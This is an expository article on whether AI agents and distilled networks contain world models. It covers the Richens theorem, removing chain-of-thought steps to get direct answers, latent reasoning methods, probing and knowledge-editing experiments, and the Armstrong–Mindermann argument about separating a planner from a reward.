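Their method recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's grip succeeds, and the true probability is 0.3. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: press a green button and then get at most *r* successes in ten attempts, or press a red button and then get more than *r*. The button it presses first shows which outcome it considers more likely. She repeats this with different values of *r*.

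| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green at *r* = 3 only if the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 attempts instead of ten, a switch at *r* = 30 narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. A less reliable robot may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.5, it can press either button at *r* = 2 and *r* = 3, but not at *r* = 1 or *r* = 4.

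Let *P* be the true probability of a transition and *P̂* the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1−*P*) / ((*n*−1)(1−δ))).

For *P* = 0.3, a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 sub-goals has an error of at most 0.065. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound if its goals can have 1,001 sub-goals. So even an agent that usually fails must model its environment accurately if it achieves that fraction of the best possible rate on long enough goals. Its model can still be inaccurate for rare events, because even the perfect agent's bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability.

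Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption for any useful δ. The average error was still small, and it fell roughly in line with the theorem as the agents mastered longer goals.

### Agents with one goal

The theorem doesn't apply to a raw chess network. It requires an observer to give the agent different goals, but the network's only goal is to win, and it has no input for others. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent whose goals all concern the next state needn't learn any transition probabilities. That result doesn't apply here either, since winning at chess takes many moves.

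A policy for one goal can be consistent with more than one set of rules. In the counter game, the remainder rule would still be perfect if players could also take 5 counters at a time, so nobody can tell from the policy's moves whether taking 5 is legal.

An optimal policy still gives some information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from one optimal policy. Suppose there are *n* states (*n* no longer counts sub-goals) and *m* actions, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. There are *mⁿ* policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues show, by swapping the labels on the actions, that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning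 which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but 1 in *mⁿ* of them, which gives *n* log *m* bits of information.

For 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, this measure gives about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits can describe little of it. Writing the policy down as a list takes exactly the same number of bits. A table of moves therefore carries as much information by this measure as a network that plays the same moves, and the result gives no reason to think that either contains the rules in a usable form.

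### How much the theorem establishes

Even for agents with many goals, the theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the policy determines the transition probabilities, so someone who can question the agent can recover them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem's conditions. In terms of the earlier criteria, the theorem assumes that the agent passes a revaluation test for new goals and implies that its outputs contain the transition model. It doesn't establish the causal criterion, or the part of the read-out criterion that requires the outputs to depend on a representation inside the agent.

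The goals in the proof are also peculiar. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't fully observe their environment, provided that δ is below 0.5. Cifuentes points out that after its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach every state. It needs to know one probability and some arithmetic, but not how to get from one state to another. If the goals also rewarded speed, the result might no longer hold.

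Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that one failure rate covers all goals. They prove that if an agent chooses actions from the current state and goal alone and is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal on which the agent exceeds it. They therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on goals that depend on it. This allows an agent to have an accurate model of the transitions it relies on and a completely wrong one elsewhere, which seems more realistic for a trained network. However, their procedure compares its estimate with the true probability, so it can only certify an agent's knowledge of an environment the tester already understands.

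Other papers relax different assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told their task and have to work it out from experience, so any world model must be in their memory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the question of whose variables the recovered model uses. In the robot example, the observer chose to ask about successful grips, but the robot might use quite different variables.

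Adapting to new rules takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of an environment with two features, where one affects the other within a single time step. An agent can reach any goal by knowing how often each combination of features follows each action, without knowing which feature affects which. But if something interferes with one of the features, the agent needs to know this too. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already shown that agents that adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate causal model.

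A developer who wants a distilled network to keep the transition model could therefore train it on the results of searches for many goals besides winning, such as capturing a particular knight or getting a pawn to a particular square, with the goal as an extra input. An observer could then query the network much as the theorem requires, although chess would need a version of the theorem that allows for an opponent and for moves that can't be undone. The network would also have to succeed on goals it hadn't trained on, because otherwise it might only have memorised more answers.

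## Distilling chain of thought into direct answers

Developers can train a language model to answer without a chain of thought, much as they train a policy network to play without search. The chain is the inference procedure, and the world model is the knowledge in the weights plus any facts in the prompt. To describe the climate of France's capital, for example, the model needs two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris has an oceanic climate. In a chain of thought, the model writes out the first fact and then uses it to find the second, while a direct answer is just "oceanic".

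In AlphaZero, the rules are in ordinary code, which training can't change. In a language model, the same weights store its knowledge and produce both its chains of thought and its direct answers, so training on direct answers can change the stored knowledge as well as how the model answers. Training could lead to the same answer in two ways. It might teach the network to combine the two facts about Paris within one pass, or it might add a third fact, that France's capital has an oceanic climate, and leave the original two in place but unused.

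Developers can protect the original knowledge by freezing the language model. *HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this and trains a second network that reads each question and slightly adjusts the model for that question only. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the second network adjusts about 90,000. Removing the adjustment restores the original model, so the fixed-model reading holds for the frozen part, as it did for a decoder that no longer changes. But the second network may store knowledge of its own. The adjusted model also writes a short solution before its answer, so this method shortens the reasoning without removing it.

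### Why written steps help

It isn't obvious why a chain of thought improves a model's answers, since it gives the model no new data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit to how facts are spread across the training text. Pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages mention France together with the climate of its capital, so a model can learn both links well while rarely seeing them combined.

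Let *A*, *B* and *C* be variables, where *A* affects *C* only through *B*. Then

*P*(*C* | *A*) = Σ *P*(*C* | *B*) · *P*(*B* | *A*),

with the sum over the values of *B*. Prystawski and colleagues consider a learner that sees only neighbouring pairs from such a chain of variables. It chooses its estimates *q* to minimise

*H*(*p*, *q*) + *H*(*u*, *q*),

where *H* is the cross-entropy, *p* is the distribution of the training data and *u* gives every possibility the same probability. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second pulls all estimates towards equal probabilities. For neighbours, the result is a compromise between the two. For *A* and *C*, which never appear together, only the second term applies, so the direct estimate is a pure guess. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the intermediate variables always gives a less biased estimate.

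For example, suppose each variable is 0 or 1, *B* equals *A* with probability 0.9, and *C* equals *B* with probability 0.9. Then *C* equals *A* with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second term has pulled both learned probabilities down to 0.8, chaining them gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That is too low, but it is closer to 0.82 than the direct estimate of 0.5.

They also trained transformers on samples from Bayesian networks with 100 variables. Each sample contained only some of the variables, and certain pairs that strongly predict each other never appeared together. The transformers then had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other, either directly or after writing down values for other variables. Writing down these intermediate values helped only when the training samples came from small neighbourhoods of the Bayesian network. Letting the transformers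 choose the intermediate variables worked about as well as giving them the ideal ones.

In these transformers, the learned links between neighbours are the world model. A bad direct answer doesn't show that a link is missing, because the same weights give a better answer when the model writes out the steps. If the network were then trained to give the chained answers directly, it could store the 0.68 as a separate number, unconnected to *B*. A later change to the link from *A* to *B* would change the chained answer but not the stored number, just as a new prior couldn't change the clinic's card.

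### Three ways to remove the steps

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, used the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. They picked one state per layer, moving to later tokens as they went up the layers, so that the selection covered the chain from beginning to end. The training then had three steps:

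1. A student learns to answer from the question and the selected teacher states, without seeing the written chain.
2. A second network, the emulator, learns to predict those states from the question alone.
3. The emulator's predictions replace the teacher's states, and the researchers train the emulator and the student together on final answers.

A version of GPT-2 trained this way reached 96% accuracy on five-digit by five-digit multiplication, compared with 2% when trained on answers alone. The method reached 22% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems.

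Word problems caused a difficulty that multiplication didn't, because the teacher could write the same step in different ways. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that minimises its average error will predict a hidden state halfway between the two, which matches neither. Deng and colleagues therefore let it predict several alternatives with a probability for each. They also point out that step 3 uses only final answers, so the combined system may reason differently from its teacher.

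A simpler method came about half a year later. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that writes the full chain. They deleted the first token of the chain from the training examples, trained the model a little more, deleted the next token, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained. For 12 × 34, the chain is 48 + 360, which takes six tokens, and the answer is 408. Sudden deletions made training unstable, so they occasionally deleted a few tokens early, and they reset the training algorithm's running averages after each deletion.

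The table shows their results for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Written steps | Trained on answers alone | Steps removed in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

A chain of thought for nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, and the network was 11 times faster without it. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to answer without writing some of the chain. When it wrote only part of the chain, it got over 70% right and was four times as fast as when it wrote the whole chain.

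A third method is closer to distilling search. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), the model writes out its reasoning, a filter keeps the final answers that look reliable, and the model then trains on only the questions and those answers. This worked for some kinds of reasoning but failed on maths word problems that need a chain of thought.

The other two methods give the network more information than a chess policy network gets from visit counts, which record the moves the search preferred but not the lines it examined. Hidden states and partly deleted chains also carry information about intermediate results, so the network is more likely to learn to compute those results and less likely to find some unrelated way to the same answers.

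### Direct answers in 2025 and 2026

Removing steps in stages has helped much less with word problems than with multiplication. In their own tests on GSM8K, Deng and colleagues raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B's direct answers from 38% to 51%, compared with 68% for written reasoning. But Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, found no gain on similar problems. (This is not the Amos who wrote the tutorial on amortised optimisation.) Their 1.5-billion-parameter network scored 34.0% after staged removal, 34.1% after ordinary training on answers, and 60.5% with written reasoning.

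Many researchers now replace the written steps with *latent* ones, in which the network does extra rounds of computation on lists of numbers instead of words. Coconut feeds the network's last hidden state back in as its next input. CODI does this too, and also trains the network to match a teacher that writes its reasoning. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut's training checks only the answer and CODI's checks the line of reasoning as a whole. *SIM-CoT* adds a training signal for every latent step, which makes the training more stable. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, present FLaRe, which starts from random noise and refines it over several rounds into a compressed line of reasoning. They compared these methods on GSM8K:

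| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 59.7% | 62.5% | 72.4% |
| Trained on answers alone | 27.3% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Steps removed in stages | 32.9% | 36.5% | 42.1% |
| Coconut | 28.2% | 36.1% | 45.3% |
| CODI | 39.1% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| FLaRe | 53.8% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

FLaRe can reach 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. But its extra rounds give the network more steps in sequence, so its answers aren't direct in the sense of the second and third rows. Networks that do answer directly are still 26 to 30 percentage points less accurate than written reasoning. All of these networks are small by current standards, and the gap may be different for larger ones.

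The small gain from staged removal didn't carry over to other problems, either. On two other sets of word problems, the 3-billion-parameter network scored about 6 points lower after staged removal than after ordinary training on answers. This suggests that the network had learned something specific to GSM8K.

Amos and colleagues also tested questions that combine two facts, like the one about France, and the effect of staged removal seemed to depend on whether the model already knew the facts. When the original model knew both, staged removal raised direct-answer accuracy from 31.9% to 36.3%. When it had to learn them from the same training data, staged removal lowered direct-answer accuracy from 33.5% to 28.8%, although written reasoning reached 54.8% on these questions. Perhaps it is harder for a network to learn facts while also learning to stop writing out its steps.

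### Inside a network that multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a network that had lost its chain in stages. They chose the smallest one that worked, with two layers of four attention heads each. It multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The same network trained on answers alone stayed below 1%, and so did one with 12 layers. (Ordinary training isn't hopeless in general. GPT-2 Small reached 29% in the table above, and Bai and colleagues mention a network with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%.)

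For 12 × 34, the chain in the training data gives 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, and then their sum, 408. A network that has to produce the digits of the answer one by one, from right to left, can organise the same work by columns:

| Column | Products of digits | Carried in | Running sum | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
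| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In symbols, let *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on be the digits of the first number from right to left, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on those of the second. The running sum in column *k* is

*S*(*k*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *r*(*k*−1), where *i* + *j* = *k*,

and *r*(*k*−1) is the amount carried from the column before. The digit of the answer is the remainder of *S*(*k*) on division by 10, and the rest is carried to the next column. The middle digits are the hardest. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on 10 of the 16 products.

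Bai and colleagues changed single input digits and measured how strongly this affected each output digit. In the network whose chain of thought had been removed, the middle output digits depended on the input digits needed to compute them. Many of these dependencies were missing in the network trained on answers alone. A probe could also read the running sums from the first network's hidden states much more accurately than from the second's.

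The attention heads show how the first network computes the answer. At each position in the text, a head in the first layer attends to just two digits, one from each number. The hidden state at that position stores a blend of the two, from which the network can compute their product. When the network produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that store the pairs that digit depends on. The third digit from the right, for instance, depends on *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, among other products. The network stored both pairs when it processed *b*₂, and it retrieves them from that position. Bai and colleagues describe the result as a tree, with a digit of the answer at the top, the stored pairs below it and the input digits at the bottom.

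The network trained on answers alone soon learned the first two digits of the answer and the last one, and later the third, but never the four in the middle. Bai and colleagues then trained it again, adding only a second training signal that rewarded hidden states from which a simple probe could predict the running sum. With this signal, the network learned to multiply perfectly without ever seeing a chain of thought. So a network of this size can carry out the method, but ordinary training fails to find it. The Nim networks similarly failed to learn a rule for parity that they had enough steps to compute.

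These results fit the fixed-model reading better than anything found in chess networks. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues' training set for this task has only 808,000 examples, so the network can't just have memorised the answers. It apparently represents digit products, columns and carrying, and uses them for every problem. But the inference procedure did change. In the example, the chain multiplies 12 by 4 and then by 30, while the network seems to work column by column. The numbers that Bai and colleagues could decode therefore correspond to 8, 10 and 4, not 48 and 360.

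Bai and colleagues say they only partly understand how the network works. They changed the input digits, but in the experiments described here they didn't overwrite a stored pair of digits to see whether the answer changed to match, as researchers did with the squares of the chess board. The success of the added training signal is good evidence that running sums are useful to such a network, but it is less direct than an overwriting test would be. Multiplication is also an unusually favourable case, because the whole world model consists of a few rules that every problem uses in the same way.

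### Shortcuts and longer chains

A newer experiment, in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026), had a very different result. It gave small transformers a list of statements such as "A is B" and "B is C", followed by a starting item and two candidates. The network had to pick the candidate reachable from the starting item. Training problems needed three to six links, and the test also included problems with seven to twelve. The prompt contains all the facts, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure.

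Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of the same four-layer network from scratch, so none was distilled. The first answered directly, the second wrote out the chain of links, and the third received six blank tokens before its answer. The other two used six latent steps and learned only from final answers. One of these had access to the prompt while it answered, and the other had to answer from its latent states alone.

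On problems of three to six links, the latent versions were almost perfect and the version with blank tokens came close. The direct version was less accurate, and its results depended more on the random starting weights. On longer problems, the latent versions did best by a clear margin. The version that wrote out its steps did worst, although it had been accurate in the training range.

The direct version had learned a shortcut. Cheng and Zhang had tried to keep superficial clues out of the problems, but correct candidates still tended to have fewer incoming links than wrong ones. Cheng and Zhang tested whether the networks used this clue by redirecting one or two irrelevant links to give the correct candidate more incoming links. The path to the right answer stayed the same, but the direct version's accuracy fell sharply. The version that wrote its steps mostly ignored this clue but relied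 on another. It chose its first step partly by how many links led into and out of each option, and a wrong first step often led to a wrong answer.

The version that answered from its latent states alone seems to search forward from the starting item. Cheng and Zhang took pairs of problems that differed in two links at a certain depth, so that each had a different correct candidate. They ran the network on both and moved a single latent state from one run into the other. Moving an early state was enough to switch the answer when the changed links were close to the starting item, but only later states had this effect when the links were further away. This is consistent with each step extending the set of reachable items. The network has six steps and solves problems with up to twelve links, so it must cover more than one link per step.

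Removing 12 of the network's 20 components from the latent steps also did little harm. With the remaining eight, the network chose the same candidate as the full network in 90.9% of the longer problems. Without those eight, it did so in 52.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

We can't tell from this what distillation would have done to the direct version. If it had learned from chains of thought that researchers removed in stages, it might have picked up a more general method, as the multiplication networks did. But the experiment does show how little a network may need to learn when it is trained on answers alone, because a shortcut that works on nearly all the training problems satisfies the training objective as well as the facts do.

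It also raises a doubt about the teacher. The discussion so far has assumed that the written chain draws its conclusions from the world model. The version with written steps did not fit this assumption, because its chains depended partly on the same kind of clue, and a student trained on them would probably inherit the fault. Amos and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained a network to write its steps while it followed a coin through up to 10 flips. The network was perfect on such sequences but right only 12% of the time on longer ones, compared with 98% for a network that updated an internal state while it read the problem.

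### Skipped steps and unused thoughts

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) tested whether networks that answer directly go through the intermediate steps. In one problem, E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5 and A = B − 1, and the network has to give A. The values, from E to A, are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu trained probes to read each value from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

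One network was the Mistral model from which Deng and colleagues had removed the chain of thought in stages. The probes found each value in later layers than the one before. With five steps, the network ran out of layers before reaching the end, which fits the limits on sequential steps in a single pass. The other network was Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general model that Yu prompted to answer without showing its work. In that model, the probes found the first value and the final answer but hardly any values in between. Yu suspects that it guesses the answer from experience.

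Yu probed only the last token, so another possible explanation is that the intermediate results exist at earlier positions. When the equations come in order, a network can work out D while it reads the equation for D, then C at the next equation, and so on. By the end of the prompt, it needs only the latest value.

Yu also reversed the order of the equations without changing any fact or step. The table shows the accuracy of the direct answers.

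| Steps | Qwen, original order | Qwen, reversed | Mistral, original order | Mistral, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 78.2% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

With written reasoning, even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got nearly 100% in either order. Qwen's drop at five steps is what the alternative explanation predicts, since a network can't work out the values as it reads if each equation refers to one that comes later. Mistral did even worse. It really had been computing the steps, but after the reversal the probes could no longer find any of the intermediate results. The procedure it had learned evidently worked for only one way of presenting the facts. (Mistral is also about a tenth of Qwen's size, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made it more fragile.)

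Skipped steps may also explain some puzzling results about latent reasoning. Ouali and colleagues report that in earlier studies, removing the latent thoughts of Coconut or CODI hardly changed their accuracy, especially on logic problems. These networks may have learned to go straight from the question to the answer without using the latent steps.

Ouali and colleagues ran a stricter test. They changed one number in a word problem to get a twin with a different answer. Then they inserted the network's latent thought for the twin while the network was working on the original problem, and checked whether its answer switched to the twin's. The answer switched in 97% of cases with written reasoning, 32% with CODI and 7% with Coconut. With the final version of FLaRe it switched in only 37%, partly because FLaRe's thoughts about the twins were often wrong. Among pairs where FLaRe had solved both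 problems, its answer followed the inserted thought 76% of the time.

So when Coconut gets a problem right, most of the inference must happen in the pass that reads the question and produces the answer, because the latent thoughts usually aren't the procedure behind it. Coconut is in effect answering directly, and studying its latent thoughts, even at length, may reveal little about how it uses its world model.

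### Editing a fact

In most of these experiments, the researchers could change the facts by changing the prompt. Facts in the weights are harder to change, but changing them allows the sharpest test of whether a direct answer depends on the world model, because nothing in the question reveals the change. Editing methods can alter a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one particular question. Suppose researchers edit a model to name Marseille as the capital of France, then ask for the climate of France's capital without allowing any written steps. If the direct answer depends on the fact about the capital, it should change from "oceanic" to "Mediterranean". If the network has stored the climate of France's capital as a separate fact, the answer will stay the same. As with changes to the rules of a game, the tester has to pick a case where the old and new answers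 differ. Brest would not work as the new capital, because it also has an oceanic climate.

*MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, applies this test on a large scale. One part contains real changes in the world, such as a new head of state. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) counts 1,868 such edits, most of them with questions that combine two facts. Zhong and colleagues tested several editing methods on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. All the methods except plain fine-tuning were almost perfect on questions about the edited fact itself. But on questions that needed the edited fact as one of several steps, the edited models did much worse than the original model had before the edit. Results were even worse when the researchers made many edits at once.

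The edited models answered many more of these questions correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. They could therefore retrieve the new fact and use it as a step once they had written it down. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble using edited knowledge internally.

That could be because the direct answers never depended on the separate facts. GPT-J's training data might have described the climate of France's capital, and the model might have stored that as a single fact. But the editing method could also be the cause. It might change how the model completes a sentence about France without changing the information that other computations use. The position of the edit in the transformer matters too. If the network looks up the capital in its early layers and the climate in later ones, an edit in the early layers may come too soon to affect a fact that the network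 looks up second.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tries to separate some of these possibilities, again with GPT-J. It separates 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second, and varies which layers are edited and how many redundant edits are made. For each question, it also checks whether the model recalls the edited fact when it is worded differently and whether the other fact has survived. Without these checks, a wrong answer could mean that the edit had damaged something else. If repeating an edit in later layers changed the direct answers, the network must already have been combining facts, and the first edit must have missed the place where one of them was retrieved.

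GPT-J learned from ordinary text, so none of this shows what distillation does. To find out, researchers could train a model to answer two-step questions with written reasoning, then remove the steps in stages. They could then edit one of the facts and test the model on that fact, on the two-step question with written steps, and on the same question without them.

| The fact itself | With written steps | Direct answer | Likely explanation |
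|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | New | The direct answer depends on the edited fact |
| New | New | Old | The network stored the combination separately, or the edit missed the place that the direct answer uses |
| New | Old | Old | The edit changed little beyond the wording of one answer |
| Old | Old | Old | The edit failed |

The second row is the pattern that *MQuAKE* found in many cases, and the hardest to interpret. Editing several layers, as in the 2026 paper, would help distinguish its two explanations. The model must also still be able to write its steps after distillation, and training on answers alone may well destroy that ability. Developers could preserve it by keeping some examples with full chains in the training data.

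Researchers should also test combinations that the distillation never covered. If the training included the climate of France's capital, the network could have stored the answer as one item. If it included only the two separate facts, along with two-step questions about other countries, a correct direct answer means that the network can combine facts in a single pass, and its answer should then change when the capital is edited. A network might easily store whole answers for countries that come up often and combine facts for the rest, in which case editing the capital of France would fail to change the answer, while the same edit for Bhutan would work.

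## Whether there is a fact about which description is right

If a language model keeps giving the old answer after an edit, it may have stored that answer separately, or it may have the new fact and fail to use it. A single number can be ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example of the disease test, the right answer after a positive result is 0.154. Suppose a clinician who has just read that the prior is 0.01 answers 0.947. She may have the right model and an inference procedure that skips the prior, or she may be reasoning correctly from a wrong model, since Bayes' rule also gives 0.947 for a prior of 0.5. *Literal Perceptual Inference* favors the second description for base-rate neglect in general.

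This suggests an argument that nothing makes one description correct:

1. Anyone can describe a system's behaviour as a rich world model with trivial inference, such as a table and a look-up, or as a small world model with laborious inference, such as rules and a search.
2. Behaviour alone doesn't choose between these descriptions, because both fit it.
3. Simplicity doesn't choose between them.
4. Internal structure doesn't choose either, because the analyst decides which patterns of activity stand for which concepts.
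5. Nothing else could choose.
6. So when we settle on one description, we aren't discovering anything.

The counter game players already showed that a table and a set of rules can produce the same moves, but the other premises are less well supported.

### Behaviour on changed tasks

Both descriptions of the clinician fit every answer she gives about this disease and this test, but they imply different answers when the task changes. Suppose we tell her that the prior has risen to 0.1. If she accepts the new prior and reasons correctly from whatever prior she holds, she should answer 0.667, but if her procedure skips the prior, she will still answer 0.947. We could also ask her how many of the next thousand patients have the disease, before anyone tests them. If she answers ten, her model apparently contains the right prior.

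Someone who prefers the other description can repair it, for instance by adding that she keeps one prior for untested patients and another for tested ones. No finite set of answers excludes every repair. Glukhov (2026) similarly notes in *Position* that testing can show that two trained networks differ, but can't show that they agree on every input. However, each repair adds something that the original description failed to predict. Behaviour can therefore count heavily against a particular description, even though it never rules out all but one.

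### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

A preference for simple descriptions might seem to get rid of the repaired ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that simplicity fails in a closely related problem, that of working out what a person wants from what she does, without assuming that she is rational. In their setting, a policy π assigns an action to every state, and a reward function *R* gives each action in each state a score from −1 to 1. A *planner* *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the person's biases. The pair (*p*, *R*) explains her behaviour if

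*p*(*R*) = π.

Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that explains her behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Preferring simpler pairs doesn't solve this, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π for any reward function | 0 for everything | She has fixed habits and wants nothing |
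| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A program that generates the simplest pair explaining π can apply that pair's planner to its reward function to get π, then build any pair in the table with a few more lines. So none of the three pairs in the table can be much more complex than the simplest pair, provided that the programming language can express these steps briefly. Another pair, about as complex as (*p*, *R*), combines the opposite reward function, −*R*, with a planner that reverses the sign before it plans.

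They also argue, but don't prove, that any description we would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. A reasonable description has to record people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone who calls this a bias has to say how large it is in each case.

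### How far the theorem carries over

In their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and has to infer only the goal and the planner. But the same proof also works when the unknowns are an inference procedure *I* and a world model *M*, because for any *M* there is a procedure that ignores it and returns the network's moves.

The absurd pairs have counterparts too. We can call the whole network the procedure and leave the model empty, or we can call the complete list of its moves the model and looking them up the procedure. We can also reverse the sign in the counter game. A program could have rules that say taking the last counter loses, and search for a way to lose against an opponent who is also trying to lose. It would make the same moves as a program that plays the ordinary game to win.

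The argument about reasonable descriptions applies less well to chess. Human biases are messy, whereas the rules of chess and a basic search fit in a short program, and the shortest program that plays perfect chess may well contain the rules. Even then, we can't use simplicity to decide which lines of that program are the model, because calling all of them the procedure doesn't make the program any longer.

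A distilled network is more like a person because it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a chess network differs from its teacher in one position out of ten, with 30 legal moves in each and no pattern to the differences. We could describe it as the rules, the search and a list of exceptions. The list takes about 0.95 bits per position. The Leela network's 109 million weights take about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the description with rules is shorter up to about 1.8 billion positions. Beyond that, the weights are shorter. The simplest description therefore depends on how many positions it has to cover. (The code that trained the network may be shorter than both, but it describes how the network came about and not how it chooses a move.)

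In the original problem, simplicity still doesn't settle which description is right when running time is counted. Armstrong and Mindermann consider both Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time, and a stricter one that adds the running time itself. The planner with fixed habits takes no longer to run than the policy. The planner that maximises immediate reward is slower because it has to check each action against π, but it can avoid repeating these checks if it is allowed to read the reward function's code.

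In the counter game, including running time can change which program is simplest. From 21 counters, the search is simpler than the stored list by Levin's measure, but the list is simpler by the stricter measure, which counts all 489,396 positions. Neither measure separates the chosen program's model from its procedure. Running time is more useful for ruling out descriptions of a particular network. For example, a distilled network has too few layers to run its teacher's search one step at a time, so we can reject the description that it does, however short it is.

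### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which examining an agent's internals would help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could read the program she follows, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variable called "cards" represents the cards, and a neural network's activations aren't labelled.

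*Causal abstraction* is a precise account of when an algorithm describes what happens inside a system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with an algorithm that takes four bits. *B*₁ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, *B*₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal. A small neural network can implement this algorithm. One of its units is positive only when the first bit is larger than the second, and another is positive only when the first bit is smaller. When both units are 0, the bits are equal, so this pair stands for *B*₁. Another pair stands for *B*₂ in the same way.

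Researchers can test this interpretation by activation patching. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0, so the output is 0. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, *B*₁ is 0. If they copy the first pair of units from the second run into the first, the algorithm predicts an output of 1, because both comparisons now give 0. The network's output should change to match. In general, let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. The analyst supplies a mapping τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a mapping ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

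τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

for every intervention under consideration.

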